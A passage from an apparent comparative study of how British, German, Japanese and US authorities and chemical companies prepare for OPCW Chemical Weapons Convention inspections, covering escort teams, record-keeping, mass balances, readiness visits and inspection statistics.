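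Parts of the current guide look dated. It carries the name of a department created in 2023 but still includes a request for a fax line so that inspectors can report to The Hague each evening. The fax line is minor, but a site should confirm practical details with the national authority instead of relying on the guide.

### Managed access and penalties

The guide's list of managed access methods has hardly changed since 2001. A company may, for example, limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. The earlier guide also allowed companies to cover sensitive equipment such as computers and to log off computer systems, but the current one limits both measures to systems unrelated to the inspection. This small change matters because many companies now keep their stock, sales and production figures in business software. A manager who logs off the system to protect a customer list may also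 hide the records that the inspectors came to check.

Both editions warn that routine use of managed access arouses suspicion, because inspectors cannot tell whether a cover hides a trade secret or a breach of the treaty. They can fairly easily accept one cover if they hear a good reason for it, but if they see 20, they have to consider whether the company has staged the whole visit. The company must also show in some other way that whatever it hides complies with the treaty.

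A plant that wants to protect the name of a catalyst could black out that name on each batch sheet and leave the dates, reactor numbers and tonnages visible. The inspectors could still calculate the mass balance. If the plant withheld the batch sheets altogether, they might be unable to complete it, which could lead to an uncertainty. The best time to raise the matter is the opening briefing, so that the inspectors hear the reason before they see the redactions. The guide doesn't say how much concealment is too much, so a company that has never hosted an inspection will depend heavily on its escorts' judgement.

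Under section 22 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the government can serve a company with a notice to keep particular records. Failing to do so without a reasonable excuse is a criminal offence punishable by a fine. Anyone who knowingly gives false or misleading answers to a formal demand for information faces up to two years in prison. Obstructing the inspectors or the escorts is punishable by a fine under section 26, although the guide cites section 25.

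These penalties seem to work mainly as a threat. The UK National Authority's online guidance gives three examples of past prosecutions, for a ricin plot, making a chemical weapon and exporting without a licence. None concerned a plant's records or its treatment of inspectors. The government's published response to the 2006 case was a reminder to companies and did not mention a prosecution. Leniency probably encourages companies to admit problems early, which an escort team needs to help them.

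### Fewer inspections, and what that does to skills

According to the guide, Britain receives ten inspections a year on average. *The Chemical Weapons Convention UK National Authority*, an older leaflet by the Department of Energy and Climate Change, which then ran the office, put the average at eight. The annual figures support the leaflet, since Britain received 227 inspections from 1997 to 2025, or just under eight a year. Ten was nearly right for the 2010s but is too high now.

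| Years | All inspections per year | At industrial sites, per year | Organisations declaring unlisted organic chemicals, final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 131 |
| 2004–2009 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 111 |
| 2010–2019 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 84 |
| 2020–2022 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 73 |
| 2023–2025 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 66 |

Inspections in Britain reached their low point in 2022, when inspectors came once. Britain could have hosted them all year, but the pandemic was still disrupting the OPCW's work, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2022 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2023). Britain received two inspections in 2020. The OPCW had suspended most of its inspections for much of that year, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Annual Report for 2020 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2021).

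The number of inspections has not fallen steadily since then, with ten in 2024, nine of them in industry, and five in 2025. Two of the five in 2025 were at Porton Down, where the escorts' technical adviser is based, so only three were at companies.

The number of sites has declined much more steadily. In 1998, 153 organisations declared unlisted organic chemicals, and fewer than half as many did in 2025. Schedule 3 declarations fell from 14 to none over the same period. Escorts have fewer companies to visit, but the chance of an inspection has hardly changed for a company that still makes these chemicals. The OPCW inspected about one in 18 of the declaring organisations each year in the 2010s, and about one in 16 from 2023 to 2025.

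Officials in a small office can get very little practice when there are few inspections. Suppose four officials share the work and two attend each inspection. With ten inspections a year, each official attends five. With five, each attends two or three, and in a year like 2022 two of them attend none. Officials see the less common situations even less often. Britain has not had a Schedule 3 inspection since 2012, and in 2020, 2022 and 2025 it had no Schedule 2 inspection, the kind with the most demanding records check. An official who joined in 2020 could have had hardly any chance in two years to see a difficult mass balance.

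The office has also moved between at least four departments since 2001. Staff may have moved with it each time, but reorganisations often cause people to leave and files to go missing.

So far there is little sign that British hosting has suffered. The ten inspections in 2024 were a fair test, since there had been only 15 in the previous four years. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025), all ten ended without unresolved issues, and the OPCW acknowledged "first-class co-operation" at every site. This is reassuring but not strong evidence, because the government is reporting on its own performance. The Department of Energy & Climate Change's *Annual Report for 2009 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2010) also used almost the same words. An escort team can also lose some skill without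 affecting the final report, for example if inspections take longer or companies reveal more than they need to.

The UK National Authority credits its good record largely to its own experience and the preparation of the sites. If that is right, it needs a substitute for the inspections it no longer receives. Mock inspections at volunteer plants would be the obvious choice, because they would give both new escorts and plant staff practice with a mass balance or a dispute over access. But they would take time from a small team and from companies that may see little benefit.

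Plant staff have even less chance to learn from experience. At the recent rate, a typical maker of unlisted organic chemicals would host inspectors about once in 16 years. The liaison officer at such a plant will usually be doing the job for the first time, relying on the guide, any notes a predecessor left, and perhaps a visit from the national authority a few days beforehand.

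## Germany: escorts from the export-control office

Germany legally requires more of a company's preparation for an inspection than Britain, where most of it follows official advice. Since March 2024, every German company that declares Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals has had to draw up a yearly account of them, whether or not it expects inspectors. The government proposed this in an amendment bill drafted in September 2023, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2023). The bill says Germany is among the countries the OPCW inspects most often because of its strong chemical industry.

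### Who escorts the inspectors

The German cabinet made the Federal Foreign Office the national authority in December 1992, but the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) deals with the companies, under the technical supervision of the economics ministry. Companies send BAFA their declarations twice a year, and BAFA checks the figures, passes them to the OPCW and escorts the inspectors. The Bundeswehr Verification Centre, which belongs to the armed forces, handles military matters.

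The government's bill for the original act, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (1994), explains the choice of an export-control office. The office already licensed exports of some of the chemicals and had experience of keeping weapons materials from spreading. An escort from BAFA can therefore arrive with a good idea of what a company makes and sells. But the company may be more guarded, because BAFA decides on its export licences and can fine it for bad records.

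BAFA's short web page *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives two main aims for the agency's escort work. BAFA should ensure that inspectors can exercise their rights and fulfil their mandate, and that companies can safeguard their own rights, particularly in protecting confidential know-how. The 1994 bill is slightly weaker on the second aim, requiring the escort team to take the company's legitimate interests into account only as far as circumstances allow.

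Under the 1994 bill, the verification centre escorted inspectors at defence ministry sites and the export-control office (BAFA) escorted them at all other sites. The amendment divides the work by type of inspection, so that the office with the most expertise provides the escorts. BAFA now handles all routine Article VI inspections, apparently including any at a military laboratory that makes Schedule 1 chemicals. The verification centre handles most of the others, such as inspections of old chemical weapons, which still turn up in Germany from time to time.

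A challenge inspection could involve both a chemical works and a barracks. When a request arrives, the Foreign Office decides whether the main focus is civilian or military. BAFA provides the escort team if it is civilian, and the verification centre does if it is military. In either case, BAFA remains responsible for any company involved and the verification centre for any military site, and the team should include at least one person from the other office. This arrangement is sensible in principle but could be hard to carry out at 12 hours' notice, because two offices that normally work separately would have to share a team. A joint exercise would be the obvious way to test it.

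### Orders from the escort team

The inspectors have no legal power over a German company. They put their requests to the leader of the escort team, who can turn them into binding orders. If an inspector asks for the batch log of a neighbouring reactor and the plant manager considers it irrelevant, the leader can order the company to produce it. The company can object but has to hand over the log in the meantime. The government argued in 1994 that a company could otherwise delay an inspection until time ran out. The Foreign Office may comment before anyone rules on the objection.

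The leader also makes the final decision on closed areas. As in Britain, a company that keeps inspectors out of a room has to show compliance in some other way. Under the amendment, if the leader does not find this convincing, the company has to open the room. A German company therefore can't rely on managed access alone to protect a secret. It has to persuade its escort first, preferably before the inspectors arrive.

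Company staff may refuse to answer a question if the answer could expose them or a close relative to prosecution or a fine, and the law requires that they be told of this right. An escort leader therefore needs to know German procedural law as well as the treaty and some chemistry. Neither the 2023 bill nor BAFA's web page explains how BAFA trains its escorts for this.

The 1994 bill allowed the government to exempt some inspections from needing an escort. The amendment removed that option. The government justified the change by saying that experience had shown an escort was always necessary, but it gave no examples.

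Germany also accepts liability for damage an inspector causes to a company. The amendment extends this liability to breaches of confidentiality by OPCW staff, as long as the OPCW learned the secret through a German declaration. The Bundestag paper states that no damage from such a breach had come to light since the treaty took effect, although a company that loses a trade secret may never find out how its competitor got it.

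### What companies have to do

The 1994 bill already required a company, if the authorities asked, to name an inspection officer with the power to give instructions inside the company and make decisions on its behalf. The role goes further than a British liaison officer's, because the German officer can decide on the spot who opens a locked door. The company also had to brief the inspectors, provide rooms and transport, take samples on request and help review the preliminary findings.

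The amendment became law in early 2024. Germany's federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published it as *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2024). The final text matches the bill on escorts, records and company duties.

| Subject | 1994 bill | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection without an escort | Possible if a regulation allowed it | Not allowed |
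| When the company must help | During the inspection | Before, during and after it |
| Record-keeping | No specific duty | Continuous records, plus a yearly account for Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals |
| Closed areas | Show that nothing prohibited happens there | The same, or open them if the escort leader is not satisfied |
| After an inspection that misses its aims | No specific duty | Clear up open questions, fix the faults and accept another OPCW visit |
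| Maximum penalty for failing to cooperate | Five years in prison, if the act could seriously harm foreign relations | A fine of €20,000 |

The penalties became milder even though the duties were now more detailed. The government considered prison disproportionate for what it called purely administrative offences, and noted that the police could overcome any resistance to an inspection. A €20,000 fine is small for a large chemical company, so it probably matters less than the embarrassment a failed inspection would cause the company and Germany.

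### The yearly account

The new record-keeping duty applies to every company that has to send in a declaration, including makers of Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals. They must record the declared data as they arise, by a method that lets inspectors verify them later. The duty begins as soon as a company knows that it will have to declare something in the current year. A plant that decides in March to start making a Schedule 2 chemical in October therefore has to keep records from March. (The bill's explanatory notes mention a lead time of six months, but the clause itself contains no such figure.)

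Companies that declare Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals have to do much more:

- record every movement of the declared chemical within the declared facility, and of the substances directly before and after it in the process;
- record how much of the declared chemical they hold at the end of each year, including stocks stored elsewhere;
- draw up a summary each year that balances these movements and lists the stocks;
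- keep the records for five calendar years after the year in which they made them.

Suppose a plant buys a raw material, makes a Schedule 2 chemical from it and turns part of that chemical into a flame retardant. The plant has to track all three substances, which makes an extra batch harder to hide because the batch would use up raw material that is still in stock according to the records. Tracking would not reveal the extra batch if the plant also left the purchase of its raw material off the books.

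When inspectors arrive at a Schedule 1 or 2 site, the company has three hours to produce its yearly summaries and the records behind its declarations, for the past three calendar years and the current one. The treaty allows the same three hours for the opening briefing, so the papers should be ready when the inspection itself begins. The deadline does not cover records of individual movements, but the escort leader can demand them. The leader can also ask the company to measure its stocks, and the inspectors may check the result.

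BAFA can ask for the previous year's summary at any time, without waiting for an inspection. If the figures don't add up, it can order the company to explain and to hand over the detailed records. In the earlier example, the plant's tank should have held 6 tonnes but held only 4. With a yearly summary, BAFA could notice the missing 2 tonnes the following spring, when the shift supervisor may still remember a leaking valve. Otherwise, the gap might first come to light three years later, in front of the inspectors. The law doesn't require BAFA to make this check, so its value depends on how often BAFA asks for the summaries.

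### More work before, less work during

The government said that under the amendment companies would spend more effort recording and preparing data, and in return would have less to do during inspections. This is plausible, because it is easier to balance a year's figures in January than to reconstruct three years of them in the week before an inspection. The organisers of the 1989 West German trial also credited careful preparation for their inspection taking only one day.

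But the bill asserts this trade-off without giving evidence for it. It does not report how long inspections in Germany take, how much of that time is spent on records, how many inspections missed their aims or how many companies could not produce a balance. It does not quantify the extra work or the saving. Its section on time limits and evaluation rules out a time limit and does not provide for an evaluation.

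The government also said that the new duties match what OPCW inspectors already expect. If so, well-run companies were keeping most of these records anyway, and their extra work and savings will both be small. Companies with poor records would have the most new work but would also gain the most, because they are more likely to spend an inspection searching for invoices.

The yearly summary also suits some companies better than others. A Schedule 2 site that is inspected every three or four years, as British ones are, needs figures for about three past years each time, so the summary adds little work that it would not have had to do eventually. A site that is never inspected gains nothing in return. There are probably a number of these, because companies must draw up a summary once they reach the declaration threshold, which is well below the quantity that makes a site subject to inspection.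 The government discussed the risk of excessive burdens with the German Chemical Industry Association, but the Bundestag paper does not record the association's view.

Any saving will also take time to appear. The law took effect on 5 March 2024, so inspectors will not see three full calendar years of records kept under the new duty (2025 to 2027) until 2028. BAFA could test the government's claim fairly easily by then, since its escorts attend every routine inspection and could note how long the records check takes and how often it stalls.

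### Help before an inspection

A company also needs people who can explain its records, but much less is known about how BAFA helps with this. Its web page covers declarations and escorting, but neither the page nor the 2023 bill mentions preparatory visits, seminars or mock inspections. This is weak evidence about whether BAFA gives such help, because an office might well describe it in leaflets or provide it by telephone.

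The law lets BAFA enter a company's premises, read its documents and carry out checks, but the government wrote in 1994 that officials should use the right of entry only when they had doubts about a particular company, not for regular visits. The notes to the amendment likewise refer to justified individual cases. Such a visit is closer to an investigation than to a British preliminary visit.

Companies now also have to support the authorities in preparing an inspection. The government's main example was monitoring vehicles that leave a site before a challenge inspection. The clause could also be read as a basis for preparatory visits, but it does not require BAFA to coach a company or rehearse with it.

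The amendment provides for an official readiness check only after an inspection has failed to reach its aims. The company then has to answer the open questions in the final report and correct the faults, and BAFA can visit the site to check whether the corrections will be enough. If the OPCW wants to return for a clarification visit, the company has to accept it. BAFA's check could be useful because BAFA would know which questions the inspectors had been unable to settle. A check before the first inspection would be more useful still, because BAFA could find a missing record before it led to an uncertainty in an OPCW report.

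## Japan: readiness surveys before an inspection is announced

Japan's economy ministry (METI) visits Schedule 2 sites before the OPCW announces an inspection, to find out whether they could host one at short notice. METI calls this visit a *jittai chosa* ("survey of actual conditions"), and its 2022 manual for Schedule 2 sites is mainly a guide to preparing for it. German law, by contrast, provides for an official readiness check only after an inspection has failed.

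The survey is a preparatory visit, not a mock inspection, and nobody works against the clock.

METI visits sites this early because it doubts that they could get their documents ready after an inspection is announced. The lack of time is clearest when inspectors plan to test samples at the plant, because the Japanese side then needs its own laboratory there, running continuously from the Friday before the inspection. With the notice usually given in 2022, a site would have had about two days to clear a room, cool it and perhaps rewire it. Today's longer notice makes this easier.

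The officials ask only whether a site could be ready after a short period of further work, whenever notice of an inspection arrived, so not everything has to be finished when they visit. This standard seems sensible, since a company that can safely admit to a missing file has less reason to hide it. But the manual does not state how often METI repeats the survey or whether every Schedule 2 site gets one, so it is hard to tell how many sites are ready at any given time.

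### What the officials check

The survey covers five things:

- the briefing paper for the inspectors, in English;
- the route for the site tour;
- the state of each plant and facility;
- how the site makes and stores its records;
- practical matters such as rooms, lunches and communications equipment.

A checklist at the back of the manual turns these into questions. Some look trivial. Does the site, or the nearest convenience store, have a fax machine and a copier? Can it arrange lunch for about ten people? Are the escorts' radios, which are not explosion-proof, allowed in the plant? (The manual prints their technical specifications so that the site can check.)

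Another question is where on the site the declared latitude and longitude were measured. Inspectors take their own reading with a GPS receiver and ask for an explanation if the two differ. Staff can easily explain a gap of 100 metres if they remember that the declared position was measured at the main gate, for example.

Other questions concern the substance of the inspection. Officials ask which facilities the company does not want to show and why, so the company has to work out its reasons before an inspector asks. They ask whether it can explain, step by step, how its production logs add up to the declared tonnage. If another company has buildings inside the fence, they ask to see a lease or land register that proves it. If the site has been inspected before, they ask whether the company has spoken to the person who handled that inspection.

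The question closest to a rehearsal is whether staff can explain what each piece of equipment is for and why the site has it. An official can easily test this by pointing at a scrubber (a device that washes waste gas) and asking the plant manager about it. However, the official already knows roughly what a good answer is and wants the manager to find it, whereas a mock inspector would keep questioning the manager after a weak answer.

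### METI Chemical, a worked example

The manual contains a model briefing that companies can fill in with their own details. The model uses an invented company, METI Chemical Co., Ltd., and a second copy has notes in Japanese on what belongs in each field. The invented site, YY Plant, is about 120 metres by 60. Its briefing begins with maps, the nearest hospitals, an organisation chart and an office plan on which the company shades the areas it wants inspectors to stay out of.

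Many of the notes are about consistency. Plants must have the same names on the site map as in the declaration, and departments must have the same names on the organisation chart as on the staff's business cards. An inspector who reads one name in the declaration and another on the door has to ask whether both names refer to the same plant.

One of the company's plants, P1, makes thiodiglycol, the mustard gas ingredient. A single row of the template lists the plant's substitution reaction run in batches in a stirred glass-lined reactor, a two-storey building with natural ventilation, a control room, a detector for the toxic gas ethylene oxide, and drums for the finished product. A similar table covers the rest of the site, from the waste-water plant to the medical room, where a nurse is on duty in the daytime and a doctor comes once a month.

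The company also fills in a mass balance for each month of the current year and the previous three calendar years. If inspectors came in June 2027, METI Chemical would need figures from January 2024 up to the day of the inspection. It might need older figures if its last inspection was before 2024.

The form covers the size, concentration and number of production batches. Suppose that in March P1 ran ten batches of 2 tonnes, each 95 per cent thiodiglycol. It made 10 × 2 × 0.95 = 19 tonnes of thiodiglycol. If it started the month with 5.7 tonnes and shipped 15.2, it should have 9.5 tonnes left. At the same concentration, that would fill 50 drums of 200 kilograms each, which an inspector can count in the warehouse.

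Suppose the clerk who enters the production figure forgets to adjust for concentration and writes 20 tonnes. The books then show a closing stock of 10.5 tonnes, which is one tonne more than the drums contain. METI cites this mistake in its manual for makers of unlisted chemicals as a known reason why inspectors start to doubt a site's numbers. Another is that different employees calculate production in different ways.

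Inspectors look first at the yearly totals and the stocks at the start and end of the year. Then they pick certain months and ask for the batch records for those months. The company can't know which months they will choose, so it needs records for all of them.

The list of chemicals covers every product, raw material and laboratory reagent, each with its registry number. In the template, thiodiglycol appears as both a product and a reagent. Two of the raw materials listed there, triethanolamine and phosphorus oxychloride, are on Schedule 3. A company that thinks only about the chemical it declares could easily overlook these two, but inspectors will want to know what they are for, whether the site makes them and how much it handles.

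**English names for records.** Records can stay in Japanese, but inspectors always ask what each document is called in English, because their report has to name the evidence they relied on. METI therefore tells companies to choose the English names beforehand. If METI Chemical's shift supervisor calls a document the "daily production report" and the accountant calls it the "operations log", the inspection report may list one document as two.

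The site needs a lockable room for the inspectors and a meeting room for about 20 people, which also serves as a workroom for about eight escorts and interpreters. An inspection with sampling requires two more rooms of about 20 square metres, one for each side's instruments, each with air conditioning and three electrical circuits. If the wiring is inadequate, officials ask who could install a temporary supply, how long it would take and what it would cost. The company can bill the inspectors for the work.

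**Interpreters.** Inspectors work in English, but METI wants company staff to give the briefing and answer questions in Japanese so that everyone on the Japanese side can follow. The inspection team hires a Japanese firm, which provides two interpreters. They hear almost everything and, unlike the escorts, are not bound by the secrecy rules for public servants. The manual includes a one-page pledge in which the interpreter promises not to disclose what they learn, during the job or afterwards. The pledge does not cover information that the interpreter already had or lawfully obtained elsewhere. The escorts arrange the pledge between the company and the interpreting firm.

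Inspectors sign the site's safety rules when they arrive in Japan. The template bars them from touching equipment and from using mobile phones in the plant area. It also bars them from areas where equipment is running, unless they and the escorts agree otherwise. Taken literally, that last rule would keep inspectors out of most of a working plant, so the escorts would do well to agree on exceptions with them before the tour.

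The last page of the manual is for the company's own use and can be in Japanese. On it, the company lists and dates everything that has changed since the previous inspection, such as a new plant, a higher capacity or a renamed department. To complete it, somebody has to reread the last inspection report and three years of declarations. This is probably the most valuable page for a site where the previous host has left.

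### A second visit after notification

Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, METI conducts another kind of preparatory survey, the *jizen chosa* or "advance survey". According to METI's overview of March 2026, it consists of an online meeting and a site visit. Officials from the ministry, its regional bureaus and the National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE), a government technical institute, check the briefing paper and find out what rooms and services the site can offer. In a short summary from 2024, however, METI says it conducts these surveys only where necessary.

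| | Readiness survey | Advance survey |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the OPCW announces an inspection | In the roughly ten days between the announcement and the inspection |
| Sites | Schedule 2 | Any site that is about to host inspectors, where necessary |
| Form | Visit | Online meeting and visit |
| What the site can still change | Record-keeping, briefing, rooms, wiring | Briefing, rooms, tour route |

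A Schedule 2 site can get both the earlier and the later visit. The main advantage of the earlier one is that a plant can start filling gaps in its records the next day, and may have a year or two of good figures by the time inspectors come. The later one deals with a particular inspection, with known dates and named hosts, and staff will probably take it more seriously.

### Sites that make unlisted chemicals

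OCPFs have to rely mostly on the later visit. METI's manual for these sites, revised in November 2023, describes no readiness survey, but it states that officials will visit after notification wherever possible to help with preparations. The most likely reason is the number of OCPFs. For 2026, companies filed 74 of the forecasts required by law for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. They filed 550 reports on their activities in 2024, which also cover unlisted chemicals, imports and exports.

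The manual does now encourage companies to prepare earlier. METI's 2019 edition was written for a plant that had already received notice. It opened by telling the plant that the OPCW had selected it and asking it to send contact details and the times of its lunch break at once. The 2023 edition is for every site that might be inspected, and it asks them to keep the manual within reach and pass it on when the person in charge changes. METI also lectures to companies, and in December 2025 it briefed members of the Japan Chemical Industry Association on hosting inspections.

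The tone also changed. In 2019 the most important aim was to make the inspectors accept that the site was clean and say so in their report, while in 2023 it was to have them verify that the site was clean. The newer wording is better advice, given how inspectors in the British practice challenge inspections reacted to being steered.

Most of the manual's practical value lies in its list of likely questions, since a plant manager would hardly guess some of them:

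| Inspectors may ask about | What they want to rule out |
|---|---|
| Leak-proof pumps and double or triple pipes | Equipment too elaborate for the declared product |
| Buildings kept below outside air pressure | Containment of a very poisonous gas |
| Antidotes such as atropine in the medical room | Preparation for nerve agent poisoning |
| Emergency showers that use something other than tap water | Decontamination after contact with a Schedule 1 chemical |
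| Protective suits and gas masks | Work with chemicals that the site has not declared |

METI recommends short answers that give a reason, such as that the law requires a detector, that a line makes the process more efficient, or that the company used a vessel for an old product and no longer needs it. Staff who don't know the answer should tell the interpreter that they will check, rather than answer vaguely. The easiest way to show that there are no special antidotes is to open the medicine cabinet.

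The manual also describes an inspection that went wrong. Inspectors asked about an ordinary stainless-steel reactor, and the company said it could not answer because the matter was a company secret. The inspectors' attitude changed immediately. They searched every corner of areas where a quick look would have been enough, asked detailed questions, and took several times longer than usual. METI presumably means that the walk through the plant took longer, not the whole inspection, since the treaty limits that to 24 hours.

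Here, a single badly chosen answer caused the kind of suspicion that the UK National Authority warns about. An advance survey might well have missed the problem, because a manager who trusts METI's officials would have told them about the reactor. Someone playing a foreign inspector would have been more likely to provoke the same answer.

The records check at these sites is lighter than at a Schedule 2 site. If a plant makes many products, inspectors choose two or three, including at least one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine if the plant makes any. They trace two or three months of figures back to the daily logs. Companies with standard business software can show the data on screen.

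METI Chemical appears in this manual too, with 16 products from five plants. The site makes 6,240 tonnes a year of one product, a polymer. The treaty does not count polymers, and the manual includes a note for companies to leave them out. Without the polymer, the site's total is 5,294 tonnes. A company that included it would more than double its total and could declare the wrong production range, even if every log behind the figure was correct.

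### The escorts and NITE

Japanese escort teams combine officials from METI with specialists from NITE. The manuals give the team's size only as "several" people, but the space they specify suggests five or six, plus two interpreters. That is about twice the size of a British team. According to METI's outline of its treaty work, its regional bureaus receive companies' declarations, and both the bureaus and NITE attend inspections. An escort from the local bureau may therefore already know the company from its declarations.

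NITE's web page *On-Site Inspection* describes the institute as the main member of the Japanese side during inspections, where it observes and supports the OPCW's work at the plant. NITE also conducts its own inspections, under Japanese law, of the laboratories and firms that hold licences for Schedule 1 chemicals. Its staff therefore have experience asking inspectors' questions as well as helping others answer them. They would be obvious candidates to play the inspectors in a mock inspection, although neither NITE nor METI describes using them this way.

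NITE's most specialised job is to test samples alongside the inspectors. Site staff take a sample at a place the inspectors choose. The inspectors analyse one part in their room, and NITE analyses another in its own, with similar instruments, to check the OPCW's result. For example, the inspectors might detect a trace of a scheduled chemical that the site has never handled. If NITE finds it too, the site has to explain why it is there. If NITE does not, the escorts have evidence to support asking the inspectors to look for contamination or a mistake before they write anything down.

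The 2022 manual told companies to expect about one inspection with analysis a year somewhere in Japan, but that was already out of date. The one in 2025, when NITE ran the parallel tests, was Japan's first in six years. The pandemic explains only part of the gap. Analysts can practise with their instruments at any time, but that doesn't teach them to set up a laboratory in a factory meeting room over a weekend, and some of the people who last did so may have left.

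### Inspection numbers and workload

Japan received 17 inspections in 2025 and about 380 in the 28 years since the treaty took effect. Britain received 227 over almost the same period. Before the pandemic, Japan usually received 20 to 25 a year, according to METI's overview of March 2024. The OPCW postponed its inspections in Japan from March 2020 and resumed them in November 2021. Japan received 16 in 2023.

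METI reports that all of these inspections ended without serious problems. This doesn't show how much the readiness survey contributes, because OCPFs have apparently done just as well without one. The length of inspections might be a better measure. A Schedule 2 inspection normally lasts from Monday to Friday but can finish on Thursday if it goes smoothly. METI could check whether sites finish early more often after a recent survey.

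In 2020 METI estimated that each inspection took officials about two weeks, including preparation. With 20 inspections a year, that comes to 40 weeks, unless some overlapped. Since 2023 Japan has let inspectors visit three sites on one trip, which METI presents as part of its effort to reduce the burden on industry. By 2024 the ministry's estimate was two to three weeks for a trip covering one to three sites.

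Combined trips could save officials a lot of time. Four three-site trips covered 12 of the 17 inspections in 2025. If the other five inspections took three to five trips, there were seven to nine trips in total, or 14 to 27 weeks of work. At the old rate, 17 separate inspections would have taken 34 weeks. The true saving is probably smaller, since the inspections alone can last up to two and a half weeks on a three-site trip. METI's figures are also in weeks, so they do not show how many officials each trip occupies.

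### Bringing new escorts up to speed

Officials in Japanese ministries usually change posts every few years, so METI regularly has escorts who have never hosted an inspection. In March 2026 METI was preparing a quick guide for them, condensing its internal manual into the essential steps so that a new appointee can carry them out in the limited time available. The ministry describes the guide as a manual for the initial response. Starting there is reasonable because the first deadline comes only an hour after the OPCW's notice.

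METI was also trying out shared online files with NITE, so that staff at both could edit the same documents during an inspection. This should help newcomers a little, because they can see what more experienced colleagues have written and changed.

A quick guide can list whom to telephone and which form to send, but it helps a new escort much less when an inspector asks to enter a room that the company has shaded on its plan. Neither the 2026 overview nor the manuals for companies mention a course or practice inspections for escorts, so escorts probably learn this part of the job mainly by watching colleagues. Japan has more opportunities for that than Britain. On a three-site trip, a newcomer could watch the first inspection, help with the second and take on a real share of the third, all within about two weeks. Readiness surveys also offer some practice, because a new official can go through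 the whole checklist at a working plant with no OPCW inspector present.

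## United States: site assistance visits and host teams

The US Commerce Department has offered the same two kinds of visit as Japan, one before the OPCW announces an inspection and one after. It has come to rely mostly on the second kind over the years. BIS, which was called the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) until April 2002, runs the visits.

### The decline of the early visit

In an older edition of its handbook, BIS offered companies a free "site assistance visit" before any inspection was announced. After an inspection was announced, BIS also sent an "advance team" unless the company declined its help. The two visits covered much the same topics, but the advance team had far less time.

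Site assistance visits were common at first. In fiscal 2002 BIS made 16 visits and hosted eight inspections. By February 2006 it had made 81 visits and hosted 67 inspections, according to its *5-Year Review of Industry Implementation* (2006). In November 2008 BIS put the total at 84 visits (Bureau of Industry and Security 2008), and at about that time it held a ceremony to mark its hundredth inspection. Unless the 2008 figure was out of date, BIS had made three visits in almost three years while hosting about 33 inspections.

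The most likely reason is that the need had shrunk. By 2006 inspectors had been to every Schedule 2 site open to inspection at least once and were turning to Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, where inspections are shorter. But many companies had never had any help. The United States had more than 640 declared sites in 2006, so 81 visits could have reached at most about one in eight of them.

BIS was still advertising early visits in February 2006, but its current handbook doesn't mention them. It describes only help from the "host team" (the American name for the escort team), given after notification and if the company asks for it. The text uses the Defense Department's new name, the Department of War, so BIS edited it after September 2025.

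Other documents still mention site assistance visits. The current edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* describes help after notification but ends by inviting companies to request a visit. In 2025 the Commerce Department also told the White House budget office, in its *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, that BIS makes these visits. A company can probably still get one by phoning, but a manager who reads only the handbook would not know to ask.

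### Preparing a plant, step by step

The older handbook has a checklist for both visits, and today's host teams offer help with most of the same things.

Officials check that the figures in the site's declaration are current and that the site has a copy of what the OPCW received. BIS found in its five-year review that some companies had based their declarations on accounting data such as sales, usually because someone at head office had filled in the form. If a plant made 240 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical but sold only 190, a declaration based on sales would wrongly put it below the 200-tonne threshold for inspection.

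The company rehearses its opening briefing in front of the officials. BIS recommends a simple block diagram of the process, without flow rates, operating conditions or yields. The company should name someone who can decide on access and confidentiality, and it can finish by proposing an inspection plan. All staff who will deal with the inspectors should attend the real briefing, so that they hear the same ground rules. The current handbook leaves the link to its example blank, but BIS offers a model briefing elsewhere on its website.

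Officials walk the site, check its declared coordinates and discuss what inspectors may ask. They also plan a route that avoids sensitive areas for the "windshield tour", a quick drive around the site.

The tour is also the first chance to show that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. The May 2004 edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons Learned from Industry Inspections* says that no site can prove a negative. BIS instead tells staff to point out that their plant lacks features a nerve agent plant would probably have, such as armed guards, blast protection or a medical room stocked for nerve agent poisoning. Some features on the list, such as alarms and posted evacuation routes, are routine in American plants, so staff have to be ready to explain them to inspectors from countries where they are not routine.

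METI prepares Japanese staff to answer questions about such equipment, while BIS wants American staff to raise the subject themselves. Raising it first probably saves time, but staff have to do it lightly so that inspectors do not feel steered.

Officials help a Schedule 2 site arrange its records so that an inspector can move quickly from the yearly total to a monthly summary and then to a single batch. Inspectors often want to compare electronic figures with paper originals, so the company needs a plan for fetching any records it stores elsewhere. At Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, BIS expects inspectors only to spot-check records such as production logs and utility reports, not to do a mass balance.

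One of the formulas that BIS now gives for the mass balance is wrong. In 2004 its formula for a plant that uses up a Schedule 2 chemical was:

opening stock + receipts = amount consumed + closing stock

The current page has "amount consumed" in place of "receipts". Suppose a plant starts with 5 tonnes, receives 40, consumes 38 and ends with 7. The old formula balances at 45 tonnes on each side (5 + 40 = 38 + 7). The current one gives 43 on the left (5 + 38) and 45 on the right, so a plant with accurate records would appear to have 2 tonnes too many. Staff who followed the page literally could waste hours looking for the source of the discrepancy.

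**The site's own escorts.** The advance team also trained the employees who would escort the inspectors. This was the closest its work came to a rehearsal, and the checklist scheduled it only for the days after notification. The current handbook doesn't mention this training.

### Secrets the company has to name

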